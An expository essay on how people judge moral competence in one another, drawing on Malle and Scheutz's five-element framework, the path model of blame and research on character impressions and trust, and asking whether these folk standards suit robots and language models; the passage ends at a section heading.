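# How People Judge Moral Competence in One Another, and Whether the Same Standards Fit Machines

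## What does it mean to judge a machine by what people expect of one another?

Moral competence is the lasting capacity to handle moral tasks: knowing the norms, judging what people do, deciding, acting, and talking with others about all of it. Psychologists have mostly studied it in humans. In *Moral Competence in Social Robots*, Malle and Scheutz (2014) proposed that social robots, by which they mean robots that work with, look after or help people, need moral competence too. They also proposed looking for its components in the capacities that make humans morally competent. Their proposal is now relevant to language models, which are AI systems that learn from text, answer in words and can also act through software.

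People judge one another's moral competence by folk expectations, which are what ordinary people, as opposed to moral theorists, expect a social partner to be able to do. For example, a hospital ward manager has to decide whether a new nurse can work nights alone. Over a few weeks, she has seen that he knows who may open the drug cupboard. When a colleague gave a patient the wrong dose, he asked how it had happened before he blamed her. He turned down a visitor who wanted a favour at another patient's expense. When the manager asked him about a missing entry in the records, he admitted that he had forgotten it. She gives him the shift because of this behaviour, without asking whether he has free will or which ethical theory he holds.

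In *Integrating robot ethics and machine morality*, Malle (2015) imagines a cancer patient who begs a robot nurse for more morphine when the robot cannot reach the doctor who would have to approve it. Suppose the robot refuses, explains why, keeps calling the doctor and does what it can for the patient in the meantime. A human nurse who did all that would have earned the manager's confidence. The manager might well come to trust the robot too, but she might or might not be right to, and most of the difficulty of the subject lies in the difference between trusting a robot and being right to trust it.

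### Why the question of moral agency stalled

Philosophers who wrote about robots and morality had usually asked whether a robot could be a moral agent, meaning a being that can do right or wrong and that others can hold responsible for it. Malle counted 41 academic publications on robots and ethics up to 2004, 88 from 2005 to 2009, and 179 from 2010 to the end of 2014. But the philosophers writing about agency did not produce a test that anyone could apply to a robot and that both sides of the debate would accept.

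In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, Behdadi and Munthe (2020) describe two camps in the debate. On what they call the standard view, a moral agent must be rational, have free will or autonomy, and be phenomenally conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be that agent. Deborah Johnson, a leading defender of this view, holds that behaviour counts as action only if the agent's own beliefs and desires give it a reason to act and cause the movement. She argues that robots have no such inner states, so nothing they do counts as action. Functionalists, the other camp, require only certain patterns of behaviour. For Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, a moral agent must interact with its surroundings, be able to change its own state without an immediate external trigger, and be able to adapt how it changes state based on experience. By that standard, artificial moral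 agents are a realistic prospect.

The main disagreement was over whether moral agency requires consciousness. Himma (2009) argues in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* that it does, because moral agents are accountable, and praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can feel something like pride or shame. Functionalists answer that nobody has direct access to anyone else's mind. People attribute consciousness and moral agency to each other based on what they can observe, so functionalists conclude that moral agency involves only those observable features. This conclusion does not follow, because behaviour could be our only guide to other minds and still be evidence of something beyond behaviour. Behdadi and Munthe report that Linda Johansson took roughly this position. She keeps the inner states as a requirement but proposes that we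 treat any machine with the right outward features as if it had them. The two sides could therefore agree on how to treat a robot while disagreeing about whether it is really a moral agent.

Requiring free will for moral agency also threatens to rule out people along with robots. Sceptics say that a robot's acts trace back to its makers because humans designed it, but a child does not choose its genes or upbringing either. Johnson appeals at one point to the "somewhat mysterious" and non-deterministic character of human behaviour. As Behdadi and Munthe point out, excluding robots on this basis has the serious drawback of exposing human moral agency to all the standard objections in the debate about free will.

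To check whether a machine acts rightly, an examiner also needs an account of what is right. Malle notes that this means either choosing an ethical system or explaining the "right" or "good" that a moral agent is supposed to strive for. A utilitarian, who looks to the total of good and bad consequences, and a Kantian, who looks to duties that consequences cannot override, would judge different robots to have failed. Philosophers have not settled this dispute for humans, so robotics researchers have to proceed without an agreed answer.

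Behdadi and Munthe suspect that the participants in this debate were not all arguing about the same thing. They find many different concepts of moral agency in use, many of them barely explained. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, calls moral agency "a slippery concept" and lists rival definitions. Vinit Haksar defines moral agents as those whom we expect to meet the demands of morality, while Gary Watson defines them as those who can act effectively and competently in moral matters. A thoroughly callous adult is a moral agent by Haksar's definition but arguably not by Watson's.

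Philosophers are still debating whether a machine could be a moral agent. Semler herself argues that an entity without consciousness could still act, have moral concepts, and understand and respond to moral reasons, and so could be a moral agent in a fairly demanding sense. *Artificial Persons* (2026) finds no conceptual reason why an AI system couldn't form judgments and restrain its actions in light of moral norms, though the argument doesn't depend on any present system being able to do so. Both positions have serious opponents, and neither gives much help to someone who has to decide this year whether a robot may hand out medicine.

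### From agency to competence

In a paper published online in July 2015 and in print in 2016, Malle builds on his work with Scheutz. He proposes to study "the competences that people expect of one another" instead of searching for one "true" moral competence. People will expect at least some of these competences from any robot they are willing to form a social relationship with. Malle lists five: a grasp of the community's norms, the vocabulary to express them, the ability to judge violations (including any feeling involved in judging), the ability to choose and act well, and the ability to discuss moral matters with others.

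Researchers in this programme first work out what human moral competence consists of, then try to build at least some of its elements into computer programs and physical machines. Throughout, they collect evidence on whether the resulting robots are suitable social partners and whether people accept them as such.

One attraction of this approach is that moral competence comes in degrees and has separate parts. We can say that a six-year-old understands promises but not yet conflicts of interest, without deciding whether the child is "fully" a moral agent. A robot could likewise have some competences and lack others, and a security robot might need different ones from a care robot. The approach also lets Malle set aside some of the old criteria, such as free will in the metaphysical sense. He argues that the purpose of blame is to give offenders reasons not to repeat the offence, so a robot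 is a sensible target for blame only if it can take criticism into account the next time it chooses.

A norm is a shared standard of what is required, allowed or forbidden in a given setting. Norms can be as local as the rule about the drug cupboard or as broad as respect for other people. Blame is a judgment of an agent for violating a norm, which differs from judging an act wrong or impermissible. If a pharmacist mislabels a bottle and the nurse gives the patient the wrong drug, the patient should not have had that drug, but the nurse may deserve no blame. Blaming someone properly requires asking what they caused, whether they meant to, what their reasons were, and whether they could and should have prevented it.

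Moral motivation is caring about acting well, as distinct from knowing what that requires. A nurse may know that he should turn a bedridden patient every two hours and still not bother. People often have the knowledge without the motivation, which is why a job reference usually covers both. Malle thinks designers could avoid some of this problem in robots, since a robot without selfish desires has no temptation to overcome.

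The most important distinction is between moral performance and moral competence. Moral performance is producing morally acceptable answers or acts, regardless of the process behind them. Joshua May, a philosopher who worked with Google DeepMind researchers on how to test AI models for moral competence, told the university news site UAB Reporter (2026), "You can perform well but not understand." For him, competence requires basing acceptable outputs on morally relevant considerations. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) makes the same distinction and describes competence as the underlying capacity to produce acceptable outputs for morally appropriate reasons.

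This is a stricter notion than the one Malle starts from. Malle treats a competence as a dispositional capacity "to deal adequately with certain tasks", which leaves open what counts as adequate and who decides. The stricter notion can be called genuine moral competence, which means getting moral matters right because of the considerations that make them right, whatever observers think. If the robot nurse withholds the morphine because a further dose could stop the patient's breathing, it may be showing genuine moral competence. If it withholds the morphine because the word "morphine" triggers a refusal, it has acted acceptably this time but would also refuse when the doctor had approved the dose.

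### A framework is not yet a proxy

Malle offers his list of the elements of human moral competence "not as fixed conditions for robot moral competence but as an orienting framework". Psychologists can use such a framework to decide what to study, and engineers can use it to decide what to try to build. It can serve these purposes even if a robot could meet every item on the list without understanding anything, just as a syllabus can guide teaching even if a pupil could cram for the exam.

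A proxy is an observable sign that people rely on in place of something they cannot observe directly, as employers use exam grades to judge what applicants know. Treating folk expectations as a proxy for genuine moral competence means claiming that a robot that meets them probably has that competence, and this further claim needs its own argument.

*When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2015) sets out to identify what may convince people to "(justifiably)" ascribe moral competence to robots. The word in brackets matters because psychologists can measure whether people are convinced, but that measurement doesn't settle whether they are justified. In *Learning How to Behave*, Malle and Scheutz want moral competence in robots for the sake of safety, acceptance and justified trust, which are three different goods. To explain what it would mean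 for a machine to care about something, Malle suggests looking at the behaviours that people treat as diagnostic of caring, such as attending to someone and helping them. He adds that such behaviours may "convincingly and justifiably" represent a caring attitude.

So there are three claims here, and someone who accepts one of them has not thereby accepted the others.

According to the acceptance claim, people will accept machines as social partners if the machines meet folk expectations. In Malle and Scheutz's fairly exact version, people will treat robots as moral agents that have some rights and obligations and can be blamed, if they perceive in the robots at least the two basic elements, vocabulary and norms, and one or more of the other three. This is a prediction about people, so it could be true even if the machines have little or no inner life, and psychologists can test it without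 taking a view on whether they do.

According to the evidence claim, meeting folk expectations is good evidence of moral competence. This claim could be false even if the acceptance claim is true. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy, Guyot and colleagues, 2025) offers a comparison with mathematics. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would reproduce their common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, and its predictions would not make it competent at mathematics. Pupils who shared that belief would still approve of its answers. In the same way, a care robot that had learned to predict what its patients approve of could win their approval, but this would show only that it predicts them well. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise distinguishes how people receive an AI system's output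 from the conditions that would justify attributing a human-like mind to it.

A sign of competence is weaker evidence the more often it appears without competence. Suppose that nine in ten competent nurses would satisfy the ward manager, and that one in ten incompetent nurses would. If she starts with even odds on a new nurse and he satisfies her, the probability that he is competent rises to 90 percent. Now suppose that a company trains a robot on the manager's own checklist until it satisfies her nine times in ten, and that the training would have achieved this whether or not the robot was competent. The odds that the robot is competent then stay where they were, even after she has watched it for weeks and seen exactly what she saw in the nurse. Whether actual machines are like this is still an open question. But even if folk expectations have a good record of identifying competent humans,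 that record does not automatically carry over to machines, and a survey showing that more patients like the robot would not help.

People can also reject a machine that is morally competent. Malle describes a military robot that reports human rights violations by the soldiers in its unit. We would want a morally competent member of the unit to report them, but the unit is likely to reject the robot as disloyal.

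The sufficiency claim, the strongest of the three, is that meeting folk expectations is all that moral competence requires. It could be false even if the evidence claim were true. A nurse who had memorised what his predecessor did and said in every case on the ward could satisfy the manager completely without being morally competent. His lack of competence may become apparent in the first case without a precedent. There are very few nurses like him, because people find it far easier to understand why patients need protecting than to memorise ten thousand cases. Satisfying the manager therefore remains good evidence of moral competence in nurses generally.

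One way to resist the example is to redefine "competence". In *Black Box Deployed*, Brophy (2025) argues that Malle and Scheutz's standard relies too heavily on inner capacities that language models demonstrably lack. He redefines moral competence as a functional property, based on reliable behaviour, and sets ten criteria for it. He argues that before deployment a system must be able to serve as a "causal proxy for human moral action". "Proxy" here means a stand-in that does the human's job, rather than a sign of something hidden. On this definition, the nurse with the perfect memory is competent as long as his memory doesn't fail. Brophy's position is consistent, because he assumes that these systems have no moral agency and asks only whether they are fit to deploy. But his definition doesn't settle whether the robot on the night shift understands why it should withhold the morphine.

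## What do people expect a morally competent person to be able to do?

Malle and Scheutz list five elements of moral competence, and the ward manager saw four of them in her new nurse. She learned about his system of norms from the drug cupboard, his moral judgment (which Malle and Scheutz call moral cognition and affect) from the wrong dose, his moral decision and action from the refused favour, and his moral communication from the missing entry. She didn't check for the fifth, a moral vocabulary, because a man who can discuss a colleague's mistake must have the words to do so.

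In 2014 Malle and Scheutz counted four components of moral competence, because they treated norms and the language for them as one. They soon separated the two, which made five. Their 2019 paper, *Learning How to Behave*, sorts the five into two constituents (norms and vocabulary) and three activities (judging, acting and communicating). Other people can see the activities but have to infer the constituents. The manager, for example, saw what the nurse did about the cupboard but had to infer whether he knew the rule.

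### Norms

In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) count an instruction as a norm in a given context only if enough members of a community follow it and demand that other members do too. This demand distinguishes a norm, such as queuing for coffee, from a common habit, such as putting milk in coffee.

This definition doesn't require a norm to be good. If soldiers in a unit keep quiet about each other's crimes and expect newcomers to do the same, silence is a norm there. A recruit who learns it quickly has mastered the norms of his unit but has got an important moral matter wrong.

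According to Malle and Scheutz, human norms depend on context, change as people keep updating them, and form a flexible hierarchy. People recognise a context from cues such as the room, the hour, who is present in what role, and what everyone is trying to do. In early research, Malle, Bello and Scheutz asked people to state what one ought to do in everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, and 95 percent of the norms they collected were specific to the scene. Agreement reached 94 percent for the most widely shared norm in a scene but only 21 percent for the eighth, so a newcomer has to learn both what the norms are and how widely people share each one.

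People who move abroad update their knowledge of norms by watching what the locals expect, what they punish and how reliably they comply. Watching can't always separate norms from other common behavior. On a hot beach, many people eat ice cream and many stand in line for it, but only standing in line is a norm. Prohibitions are even harder to learn this way, because people who obey them usually do nothing that others can see. Adults' reactions help children learn norms. Malle reports that children rarely hear abstract rules and mostly hear concrete verdicts such as "that's not nice!", from which they later work out more general rules.

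Norms form a hierarchy, from concrete rules through principles to abstract values. A nurse knocks before entering a patient's room (a rule) because patients should have privacy (a principle), and privacy is one way of respecting them (a value). Some norms also matter more than others at the same level, and their order depends on the context. When the patient's alarm sounds, the nurse goes in without knocking. English speakers use graded terms for how strongly a community demands or prohibits something, from "suggested" to "required" and from "frowned upon" to "forbidden", and they largely agree on the order of these terms. When every available act breaks some norm, Malle, Bello and Scheutz propose that an agent use these degrees to choose the least serious violation.

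Psychologists know much less about how the mind stores all this. Malle and Scheutz admit the research gives little guidance, so the three properties are based on reflection and a few studies.

### Vocabulary

Some simple moral capacities, such as recognising plainly helpful or harmful behaviour, may work without language. But adults need words for norms ("fair", "obligation"), violations ("reckless", "thief", "knowingly") and responses to violations ("reprimand", "forgiveness"). Malle and Scheutz initially argued that people use this vocabulary to represent norms, make judgments and decisions, and communicate. By 2019, they argued that people need it primarily for communication.

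In *A Social-Conceptual Map of Moral Criticism*, Voiklis, Cusimano and Malle (2014) studied how finely English speakers distinguish words for criticism. They took forty verbs from a thesaurus and kept 28 after dropping the rare and ambiguous ones. They then recruited 300 fluent speakers online and divided them into ten groups of thirty. Everyone read sentences of the form "He blamed her for the bad thing she had done", with a different verb each time. Each group rated all the verbs on a different property, such as how intense the man's emotion was, how bad the woman's offence had been, or whether he was addressing her or other people. (Malle later gave the number of properties as twelve, not ten.) Because each person rated only one property, a correlation between, say, intense emotion and bad offences could not come from a participant's own belief that the two go together.

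The verbs differed mainly along two dimensions, the intensity of the criticism and whether the critic confronted the offender or kept the criticism private or behind her back. "Lashing out" is intense and to her face, "vilifying" is intense and behind her back, "pointing the finger" is mild and public, and "disapproving" is mild and private. The Brown researchers have since extended the set to 32 verbs. On Brown University's *Moral Psychology* page, they report a third dimension, the power and influence that the criticism indicates.

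The participants agreed closely on most properties. They agreed least on whether the woman would behave better afterwards. On that question, the average rater's answers correlated with the group's at only 0.21, compared with 0.79 for how socially acceptable the criticism was. That seems reasonable, since people can hardly tell from a verb whether an unknown offender will reform. The study is good evidence that English speakers share a detailed understanding of these words. Someone who hears that the manager "admonished" a nurse will picture a different scene, and perhaps a different offence, from someone who hears that she "berated" him. But Voiklis and colleagues asked people only what the verbs imply, not whether a decent colleague needs to know the difference.

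### How people arrive at blame

Deciding who is to blame for something bad takes more work than noticing that it happened. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, set out how people do it. They stress that blame requires warrant, meaning grounds the blamer can offer to others. People can call an act wrong without being able to explain why, but they are expected to have reasons when they blame a colleague. According to *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, communities set standards of evidence for blame because it can harm the critic, the offender and the community.

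Malle and colleagues call their account the path model, since the answer at one step determines which question comes next:

1. The observer notices an event that violates a norm.
2. She asks whether a person or group caused it. If nobody did, she may be angry or sad, but she has no one to blame.
3. If somebody did, she asks whether that person acted intentionally.
4. If the act was intentional, she considers the person's reasons, which may justify it or make it worse. If it was unintentional, she considers whether the person should have prevented the event and could have done so.

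"Could have" covers both foreseeing the event and being physically able to stop it. Observers will not blame a person for an event they see as unintentional if they think the person had no duty to prevent it or no means of preventing it.

Malle and Scheutz give the example of Sharon, who took a t-shirt out of a shop without paying. The norm violation and who caused it are both obvious. Her intention is less clear, although about 75 percent of people judge from that one sentence that she acted intentionally. If observers learn that Sharon was homeless and needed a shirt, the word "needed" gives a reason, which shows that she took it on purpose, and they then consider whether the reason justifies the theft. If they learn instead that she forgot to take the shirt off before leaving the fitting room, "forgot" shows that she did not mean to take it, and they consider whether she should and could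 have prevented the mistake. Customers ought to check what they are wearing when they leave, and Sharon could have done so, so she deserves some blame for carelessness.

Malle and Scheutz say that stealing the shirt should draw more disapproval than taking it by accident, but the homeless Sharon does not necessarily deserve more blame. According to the path model, an observer who accepts her need as a justification will blame her very little, perhaps less than the forgetful Sharon. An observer who thinks that need never excuses theft will blame her much more, even though both observers have followed the same steps. Malle and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a justification depends partly on the community's norms and the observer's ideology.

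The evidence that people follow these steps is fairly good. Guglielmo and Malle gave participants brief descriptions of norm violations and let them ask whatever they wanted to know before deciding who was to blame. People who knew only that something bad had happened mostly asked who or what had caused it. Those who knew someone had caused it mostly asked whether the act was intentional, and those who knew it was intentional mostly asked for reasons. Those who knew it was unintentional asked a more mixed set of questions, many about prevention and others about background details or who else was involved. In a second experiment, the researchers offered each kind of information in varying order. Participants accepted the predicted kind fastest and most often, even with only two seconds to respond.

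Monroe and Malle tested whether people follow separate paths when judging accidental and intentional harm. They told people, for example, that Eric broke Monica's arm, which most assume was an accident. Some participants then learned whether Eric could have prevented it, and others learned of a reason he had for doing it. Those who learned of a reason took longer to revise their judgments, as one would expect if they had to go back and judge the act as intentional. The delay also appeared in a follow-up study where such reversals were more common than not, so surprise alone doesn't explain it.

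People don't go through every step every time. A listener who hears that a man forgot his wife's birthday knows at once that he didn't mean to and that he should have remembered. But some critics think the order itself is too neat. Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, argues that the process of blaming may run in both directions and repeat. A shop assistant who already blames Sharon might think of all the ways she could have noticed the shirt, and end up blaming her more. Malle and colleagues allow for revision when new information arrives, but a judgment of blame that changes how people see the causes would be harder to fit into their scheme.

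Niemi and Young (2014), in *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape*, raise a more troubling case, in which some people blame the victim even though the rapist violated the norm and caused the harm. Malle and colleagues can explain much of this. They cite findings that observers who dwell on what the victim could have done differently judge the rape more preventable and blame her more, and that people who see rape as a sexual act rather than an act of violence assign her a larger part in causing it. The path model may well describe how these observers reach their verdict, but it doesn't justify the verdict. An observer can ask all the expected questions in the expected order and still answer them badly, and we expect a morally competent person to answer them well.

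People also consider outcomes when they assign blame. If two nurses carelessly leave a bed rail down and only one patient falls, people tend to blame that patient's nurse more. Kupfer and colleagues (2026) report in *Mental states* that judgments of wrongness depend chiefly on what an agent wanted and believed. Judgments of blame depend on these too, but outcomes affect them far more than they affect judgments of wrongness. Some of the extra blame arises because observers infer from a severe injury that the agent was more careless, but some remains after researchers control for perceived negligence. Malle and colleagues are sceptical of strong claims about outcome bias, noting that researchers had trouble replicating the early studies. A nurse who knows how to blame should at least be able to say whether he is responding to what his colleague did or to how it turned out.

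### Feeling

Malle finds little evidence that people need emotions to make moral judgments, although feelings often accompany those judgments, can influence them and probably help people learn and enforce norms. Psychopaths, who lack emotional responses to other people's distress, can still recognise norm violations and tell different kinds apart. So can patients whose emotions are blunted by damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain.

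However, these findings support a narrower conclusion than Malle's. They mainly concern detecting and classifying violations, which Malle and colleagues consider much simpler than assigning blame. A person who can tell theft from bad manners without feeling anything might still assign blame poorly. Malle leaves the question open pending further research, which seems right.

Voicing a moral judgment is different because people expect the speaker to show feeling. Malle and Scheutz imagine someone remarking coldly that a man "deserves a significant amount of blame" for hitting a child in the face. The assessment is correct, but its coldness would upset most listeners. People expect members of their community to criticise violations with fitting concern or outrage, and may see a failure to do so as a defect in the speaker.

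Some evidence suggests that people are fairly forgiving of criticism delivered without feeling. In *Moral Cognition and its Basis in Social Cognition and Social Regulation*, Voiklis and Malle describe studies in which participants judged how appropriate different levels of criticism were for offences ranging from mild to severe. Participants objected to criticism that was too harsh for the offence but were more tolerant of criticism that was too mild. A critic who is too mild may therefore lose less standing than one who is too harsh, although mild criticism is not quite the same as criticism without feeling. Calm can also be useful. Malle suggests that a robot on patrol with a police officer could quietly warn him that he is about to break a rule, without the anger that would make him defensive.

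### Deciding and acting

Someone can spot every norm violation and still behave badly. Young children notice many violations but often have difficulty applying the same norms to their own plans. Malle and Scheutz hold that competent moral action requires a decision, so imitating people who behave well is not enough. They expect what they call reasoned choice, in which a person identifies the problem and the options, looks for relevant information, weighs it, and commits firmly to a course while remaining open to new facts.

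Suppose the visitor who wanted a favour asked the nurse to move her father ahead of another patient for a scan. The nurse finds out how urgent each case is, sees that the other patient would suffer from the delay, and refuses. If her father's condition worsened an hour later, the nurse would reconsider. A nurse who refused only because he had seen colleagues refuse such requests would have given the same answer, but might not have known when to change it.

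Malle says that communities welcome good behaviour from almost any source, including habit and imitation. But he thinks they put most trust in behaviour that comes from a person's character or reasoned choice, because these are most likely to produce the same behaviour when circumstances change. He also observes that the best evidence that children have grasped a norm comes from cases when they would rather break it. By that standard, the manager learned more from the refused favour than from anything involving the cupboard, because granting the favour would have been easier.

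Empathy and self-control help people settle conflicts between what they want and what they ought to do. Empathy makes other people's suffering matter to them, and self-control lets them hold their desires in check. M. R. LaChat argued that a robot, too, would need to feel the pain of others to make moral decisions. Malle and Scheutz reply that feeling pain is not what counts. They argue that something has gone wrong if a man feels his victim's pain and keeps hurting him, and that few people would say an agent fails to act morally if it reliably spares others pain by carefully considering their condition. The claim about what people would say is a guess, for which they cite no data. Malle himself grants that people trust someone who responds with empathy far more than someone who assesses their plight correctly but coldly.

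### Answering for what one did

People use morality to regulate one another's behaviour, which requires them to voice criticism and respond to it. Criticism has its own norms, including who may criticise whom. A junior nurse who is right that a consultant has the dose wrong may still handle it badly by reprimanding the consultant in front of patients, unless the patient is in immediate danger.

Like blame, the responses to it depend on whether the person broke the norm intentionally. Someone who did can offer reasons that justify the act, and someone who didn't can offer causes that excuse it. Suppose a nurse gave a patient a painkiller an hour early. He could justify it by saying, "She was in severe pain and the doctor had said I could bring it forward," or excuse it by saying, "The chart showed the wrong time." If he misread the chart, neither response will do, and he should apologise and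 say what he will change. *Learning How to Behave* includes both apologies and stated intentions to do better under moral communication.

A person who confuses these responses will sound evasive. If the nurse had decided to give the drug early, blaming the chart would be a lie, and if he had misread the chart, talking about the patient's pain would be beside the point. To answer well, a person has to know what they did and why, guess what the other person needs to hear to understand it, and think about what they could have done instead. When the manager tells the nurse that he could have asked a colleague to check, she is talking about what he should do in future as well as what he did.

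### Where the list came from

Malle and Scheutz drew their list of five elements from research in moral psychology, moral philosophy and social cognitive science. They do not report having asked ordinary people what they expect. The claim that people expect these five elements is therefore an inference from that research, and parts of it could be wrong.

For some of the elements, the inference is strong. If people refuse to accept blame without grounds and demand explanations and apologies, they evidently expect one another to be able to provide all three. Attention to intention is also widespread. Malle and colleagues point out that criminal law in the United States, Europe, Islamic cultures and China takes intention into account when grading crimes. Still, people commonly do some things they don't expect of a morally competent person, such as blaming someone too quickly.

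Some of the research asked people directly, but about one element at a time. Malle, Bello and Scheutz asked which norms apply in a scene, and the work that Voiklis and Malle describe asked how much criticism an offence calls for. The second comes closer to an expectation about competence, because participants were judging whether a critic had gone too far. Neither question could test whether the list as a whole is right. To test that, researchers would have to ask people what they expect of a morally competent person without first showing them the five elements. People might well mention honesty, loyalty or kindness before a moral vocabulary. Malle and Scheutz could perhaps fit honesty under communication and loyalty under norms. Kindness would be harder to fit, because it is less an ability than a matter of what a person cares about.

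### Competence without moral orientation

The philosopher André Schmiljun (2019) agrees with Malle and Scheutz that robots need moral competence, but argues in *Moral Competence and Moral Orientation in Robots* that competence is only one aspect of morality. He draws on the psychologist Georg Lind, who distinguishes moral competence from moral orientation, the kind of principle a person prefers to act on. Following Lawrence Kohlberg's work on moral development, Lind recognises six types of orientation, which range from avoiding injury to oneself, through respecting society's laws, to upholding universal principles of justice. Competence is the ability to apply an orientation consistently and with attention to the differences between situations. For Lind, this means resolving conflicts through thinking and discussion instead of violence and deceit.

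Two nurses may know the same norms, reason equally well and explain themselves equally clearly, yet one mainly wants to stay out of trouble while the other mainly wants to keep patients from harm. They may behave identically in front of the manager, but the first has no reason to report a mistake that nobody could trace. Evidence on psychopaths shows that this problem is not just hypothetical. Malle and colleagues state that psychopaths recognise norm violations but do not care about norms.

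Schmiljun also objects to the word "elements" because it suggests to him objects that an engineer could add to a robot or leave out at will. This is the weaker half of his case. Malle and Scheutz do say that a robot might have some competences and lack others, but they also say that judging, acting and communicating all depend on norms. And people can have some abilities without others, as when children notice violations that they cannot yet avoid committing.

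The main objection is harder to answer, and Malle and Scheutz can answer only part of it. Their system of norms already includes abstract values such as respect and fairness, and Schmiljun himself notes that Lind's orientation comes close to that system. But a person can know that a community values fairness, and even rank it correctly above politeness, without preferring to be fair.

A better reply is that Malle and Scheutz require a competent person to decide and act well, as well as reason well, so a nurse who hides his mistakes fails by their standard. They can add that people judge whether someone cares by what he does. If a nurse puts his patients first for years, making real sacrifices to do so, it is hard to see what more anyone could ask him to show.

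But this reply works only if the observer sees cases where acting well conflicts with self-interest. The five elements do not include caring about acting well, so an observer who relies on them has to infer it from conduct, and can infer little when acting well also serves self-interest. The two nurses might work a few weeks of supervised day shifts without ever facing a situation in which they would act differently.

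## How do people judge each other's moral competence, and how accurate are they?

Colleagues on a hospital ward form an opinion of a newcomer's morals within days, sometimes from one incident, without waiting for a situation that would test it. They rely on that opinion when they decide whom to trust. Psychologists mostly study these opinions as impressions of moral character, a person's lasting tendency to think, feel and act morally. Character includes moral motivation as well as moral competence, and people seldom separate the two when they judge each other. The research therefore shows how people judge motivation and competence together, and gives only indirect evidence of how well they judge competence.

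### Morality and ability

For decades, psychologists described impressions of other people mainly in terms of warmth and ability. Goodwin, Piazza and Rozin (2014), in *Moral character information predominates in person perception and evaluation*, argued that morality should be treated separately from warmth, since a person can easily have one without the other. They separated traits useful mainly for judging morality, such as "honest" and "principled", from traits useful mainly for judging warmth, such as "sociable" and "funny". When participants rated people they knew, the moral traits predicted their overall impressions much better than the warmth traits did. *Moral Character* (2025), a handbook chapter that reviews this research, describes a 1998 experiment by Bogdan Wojciszke and colleagues in which morality affected overall impressions more than twice as strongly as ability.

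How much people value ability in someone depends on what they think it will be used for. In a 2016 study by Landy, Piazza and Goodwin, participants who knew that someone was immoral preferred that person to be incompetent and unsociable too. This makes sense, because a thief who plans well can do more harm than a clumsy one. People don't always prefer the more moral person, however. Participants whom Melnikoff and Bailey asked to imagine being a prosecutor preferred a merciless juror to a merciful one, though they said they would rather have the merciful juror as a friend.

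People readily use what they know about someone's morality to judge his knowledge and skills, according to six studies with 1,567 participants in *Unethical and Inept?* (Stellar and Willer, 2019). They do this even though they believe that morality and ability are independent. A manager who catches a nurse padding his expenses may come to doubt his drug calculations. She may also underrate how well he understands the ward's norms, even if he knew exactly which one he was breaking.

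### Acts as signs of character

The path model of blame describes how people get from an event to a judgment of the person who caused it. Uhlmann, Pizarro and Diermeier (2015), in *A Person-Centered Approach to Moral Judgment*, argue that people are often trying to judge more broadly whether the person is good or bad. On this account, people treat acts as signs of character, and an act can be strong evidence of character without being a serious wrong. In one experiment, participants read about a man who beat up either his girlfriend or her cat. They judged beating the girlfriend to be more immoral, but judged the man who beat the cat to be more cold-hearted and sadistic.

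In another experiment, participants choosing an executive to hire preferred to pay one candidate an extra $1 million in salary rather than hire another who had asked for a $40,000 marble table. They thought asking for the table revealed more about a candidate's integrity than asking for more pay. This inference may be less accurate than the one about the cat. Uhlmann and colleagues cite evidence that cruelty to animals predicts a lack of empathy and later antisocial behaviour, but a taste for expensive furniture may predict very little.

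People learn most from acts that have few plausible explanations. Someone may give to charity to impress others, so observers learn less from a donation than from a theft. People also draw stronger conclusions from acts that are rare or quick, require sacrifice, or come with real emotion.

According to *Moral Character*, bad acts usually lead to stronger conclusions than good ones, and bad impressions are harder to change. The reverse is true for ability, because one poor performance doesn't disprove the talent shown by a brilliant one. In more recent work by Siegel and colleagues, however, participants watched people decide whether to give someone mild electric shocks for money, and their bad impressions were less certain and easier to change than their good ones. The earlier studies had described more extreme behaviour, which may explain the difference.

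This asymmetry creates a problem for judging moral competence, which is partly an ability. Suppose a nurse handles a conflict between two duties badly because he has never faced one like it. His colleagues will expect him to improve if they think he lacks practice, but they may hold the mistake against him for years if they think he has a bad character.

### Trusting someone because of a moral judgment

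People also judge character by what others say is right or wrong. *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* (Everett, Pizarro and Crockett, 2016) tested whether people would trust someone with money on the basis of a single moral judgment. In the version with real money, 144 Americans took part online and read about a runaway trolley that is about to kill five workers. A man called Adam stands on a footbridge next to a very large stranger, and the only way to save the five is to push the stranger onto the tracks, which will kill him.

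Each participant then learned what a partner thought Adam should do. Some partners said he should not push the stranger, because killing is wrong even if it has good consequences. Others said he should, because it is better to save five lives than one. Philosophers call the first answer deontological, in the tradition of Kant, and the second consequentialist. Utilitarianism is the best-known form of consequentialism.

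Next, the participants played a trust game with this partner. In a trust game, one player receives some money and decides how much to send to the other. The experimenter multiplies that amount, and the second player decides how much to give back. The first player therefore gains by sending money only if the second gives back more than the first sent.

Participants sent 59 percent of their money to partners who had refused the sacrifice and 40 percent to those who had accepted it. They expected refusers to return more (28 percent versus 21 percent), and 74 percent would have chosen a refuser as their partner. A preference for people who agreed with them does not seem to explain these results. Most participants would have refused the sacrifice themselves, but those who accepted it showed no preference for partners who had accepted it too.

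Everett and colleagues then varied the dilemma to find out what people were responding to. Participants still sent more to refusers when Adam could drop the stranger through a trapdoor instead of pushing him, so a dislike of physical violence could not explain the whole effect. An experiment with 740 participants compared the footbridge story with one in which Adam could divert the trolley onto a side track, where it would kill one worker. Seventy percent of those who read the footbridge story preferred a refuser as their partner, but 64 percent of those who read the side-track story preferred someone who accepted the sacrifice. Everett and colleagues explain the difference by noting that Adam uses the stranger's body as a tool on the footbridge, whereas the death on the side track is a side effect.

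In another story, a trapped soldier begs his commander not to leave him to be tortured to death. Participants sent more money to people who thought the commander should kill him (64 percent versus 51 percent), but they rated people who opposed the killing as more moral. People therefore don't always trust their money to the person they consider more moral.

### How well the finding has held up

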